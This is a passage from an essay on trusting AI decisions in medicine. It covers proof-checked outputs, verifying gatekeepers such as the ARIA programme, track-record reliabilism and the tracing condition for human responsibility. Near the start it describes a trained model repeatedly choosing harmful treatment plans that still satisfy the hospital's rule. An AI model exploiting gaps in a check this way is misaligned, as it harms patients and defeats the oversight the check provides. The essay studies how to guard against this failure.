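Suppose 1,000 treatment plans would satisfy the hospital's rule, but ten of them would harm the patient in a way the rule doesn't cover. A doctor whose choice is unrelated to these harms will pick one of the ten about 1 percent of the time. If the hospital trains a model to get patients home quickly, and the ten harmful plans happen to be the ones that shorten hospital stays, the model may recommend one of them nearly every time. A rule that worked well for years as a check on doctors can therefore fail as a check on a model.

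Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Blocking individual bad actions may not be enough either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* discusses a study of agents that carry out transactions for users, in which intercepting most of the unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task.

One remedy, suggested in Ammann's reply, is to require a proof that the proposed solution is correct and that it is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline to answer, which leaves it almost no way to steer the outcome. The hospital's rule already allows only one dose for this patient, exactly 200 milligrams. But with such a rule, a pocket calculator could find the dose, so the hospital wouldn't need an AI model.

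The hospital would want an AI model for cases that the rule does not settle, such as a patient who takes six other drugs. In those cases the doctor has to rely on the model's choice. An AI system can be both useful and strictly checked only when good answers are hard to find but easy to recognize.

### Decisions that resemble theorems

The hospital pharmacy has a problem of that kind. It has to prepare six infusions, which take 50, 40, 30, 30, 20 and 10 minutes, at two workstations. An AI model proposes doing the 50- and 40-minute jobs at one station and the remaining four at the other, so that each station finishes in 90 minutes. The six jobs take 180 minutes in total, so two stations need at least 90, and this calculation is a certificate that no schedule is faster.

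With hundreds of jobs and more restrictions, finding the best schedule can be very hard, and the certificate may look more like the lists of multipliers in the Kepler proof. But the checker remains simple, and it doesn't matter how the model found the schedule or what people trained it to do. The pharmacist still has to trust the job times on the list. If a job overruns, an infusion is late, but she can usually correct the plan during the day.

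Computer code can also have an exact specification. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a neural network that had learned to add numbers. A program turned what the network had learned into ordinary code, and a formal proof then showed that the code adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers the network had never seen.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a likely limit of this approach. A physicist who discovers an algorithm for steering a rocket can usually write it as a program, but she can't write down the procedure she uses to recognize her own mother. Similarly, the hospital's rule is easy to turn into verified code, but an experienced doctor's sense that a patient looks worse than his test results may not be.

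Verified code can still fail in use. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to guarantee that software bugs would not make the lander fail, but they had no guarantee that the landing as a whole would succeed, or even that a defective transistor in the computer would not cause a failure. He cites an analysis that attributes only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

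People can sometimes narrow a question about the world until it resembles a theorem. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both thought an earlier proposal by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro required proving that a DNA sequence is safe for humans, and objected that nobody could do this. Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed it. In his version, a biosafety board draws up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof shows only that a DNA synthesis machine will make no others. The board's members are responsible for the list, and the proof lets other people rely on the machine to follow it.

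The ARIA program has also moved toward problems with exact specifications. In early 2024 it planned to show that frontier AI could work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying gatekeeper. By May 2026 it had shifted £18 million from training AI models to building formal verification tools, and its first area of application was cybersecurity. Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She cites earlier work in which verified software components held up under sustained attack by testers, even in a helicopter with people on board.

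She still hopes to reach medical devices and decision support, but describes the guarantees for decision support as "relative to a formal model". She expects that as proof search grows, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine most carefully. The critics largely agree that the difficulty lies there, though Hatfield-Dodds is far less hopeful that anyone can overcome it.

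### Vouching by track record

Doctors prescribed drugs long before anyone could prove anything about them, and they still rely mainly on what happened to earlier patients. Tegmark argues that AI as capable as people should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, as selling drugs already is. But drug companies get those bounds from trials on patients rather than from proofs.

In *Grounds for trust*, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend this way of relying on a system, which they call computational reliabilism. They gave four sources of reliability for computer simulations: verification and validation, robustness tests, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the view to algorithms in general. On this view, someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs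 most of the time. She does not need to see how it works inside, because its reliability can be supported by other evidence, such as testing methods and the skills of the people who built it.

On this view, a doctor can have good reason to accept the model's recommendation even if nobody can explain it. It then matters whether the approved model produced the recommendation, because the hospital's tests of one model are no evidence for a dose recommended by another. A proof of inference connects the track record to this output by showing that the approved model produced it.

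Suppose the hospital tried the model on 10,000 patients and found no serious errors. The doctor can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate of serious errors for such patients is below about three in 10,000. But if one patient in 10,000 has a gene that makes the drug stay in the body much longer, there is a 37 percent chance that the trial included no one with the gene, in which case the model could be wrong about every patient who has it and still have made no serious errors in the trial.

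Conditions can change too. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without needing help. If other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the record no longer shows how safe the car is. In the hospital, a new laboratory might report kidney function in different units.

A model can also have a good record for the wrong reason. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses a program that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. A dosing model might likewise learn that patients on one ward need less of the drug, and then give the wrong doses when the hospital rearranges its wards.

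A reliabilist can fairly reply that counting past successes is only one of the four sources. Robustness tests could have exposed the program that looked for snow, and an expert might have thought to include patients with the rare gene. But these checks only catch failures that someone thinks to look for. The definition also sets the bar too low for medicine, since a model that gives 1,000 out of 10,000 patients the wrong dose is still right most of the time.

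Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the view to medical AI in 2021. They argued that reliability can justify a doctor in believing a result she cannot explain, but does not by itself justify her in acting on it. She also has to consider what this patient wants and what will happen to him if the result is wrong.

Proofs and track records can support each other in the hospital. The verified rule excludes doses that everyone agrees are dangerous, even for patients unlike any in the trial, as long as the patients' records are correct. The track record gives the doctor some grounds, though only inductive ones, for relying on the model's choice among the remaining doses.

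### Who answers for the dose

If the 440-milligram dose damages the patient's hearing, he may reasonably ask who is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their account of responsibility mainly for autonomous weapons, but they meant it to apply to other systems too. They give two necessary conditions for meaningful human control of a system. One, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons. The program that relied on snow failed to track the difference between wolves and huskies.

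The other is the tracing condition. Among the people who design or use the system, there must be at least one who

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world, and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that other people may legitimately blame her or hold her responsible for those effects because of her role.

The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. Similarly, a pilot who leaves a split-second maneuver to a collision-avoidance system may be responsible for failing to check the system before the flight. He can have other people inspect it, and if they do the job badly, the responsibility may trace back to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers have a duty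 not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

They also hold that a person's presence is not enough, because she may lack the information or the power to change what happens. A doctor who approves 60 recommendations an hour is present, but she has no time to look at the patients. Her signature gives the hospital someone to blame, but the tracing condition is meant mainly to ensure that somebody is able and willing to prevent the harm.

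Suppose the hospital's pharmacist understands the checker completely, but nobody understands how the model chooses a dose. For a theorem, understanding the checker is nearly enough, because someone who has also read the statement knows what she is vouching for, even if the proof is 17 million lines long. For a dose, the pharmacist must also understand what may happen to the patient, which depends on what the rule leaves out and whether the record is right. Still, the tracing condition requires someone to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, not how it reaches each decision.

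Whether the pharmacist can meet the condition in this way seems to depend on how wide a range of doses the checker accepts. Suppose it accepts only doses between 190 and 210 milligrams for this patient, and she would answer for any of them. Then she doesn't need to know why the model chose 200. If it accepts anything up to 400 milligrams, and she would not answer for 400, she is relying on the model's choice as well as on the checker. She needs other grounds for trusting that choice, such as the model's good track record with similar patients or her own judgment of the dose.

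She also has to recognize that she is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite research suggesting that people feel less responsible for decisions when they depend on computers to make them. A strict checker could make this worse if staff come to assume that any dose that passes must be right. The hospital can help by telling the pharmacist exactly what she is responsible for and giving her the time and authority to refuse a dose.

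The tracing condition requires one person who has both kinds of understanding. In a large hospital, an engineer may know the model's weaknesses, a pharmacist may know the rule's limits, and a nurse may know the patient's state. Hardwig thought a group could know something no single member knows. But if nobody in the hospital understands enough of the whole to foresee the harm, the tracing condition is not met, however well each person does their job.

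Like the pilot, the doctor who signs can rely on other people's checks instead of repeating them if she has good reason to think they were done. If she asked whether someone had confirmed the patient's weight and the nurse wrongly said yes, the nurse bears much of the responsibility for the overdose. The people who designed a form that accepted "110" without showing the unit may also bear some.
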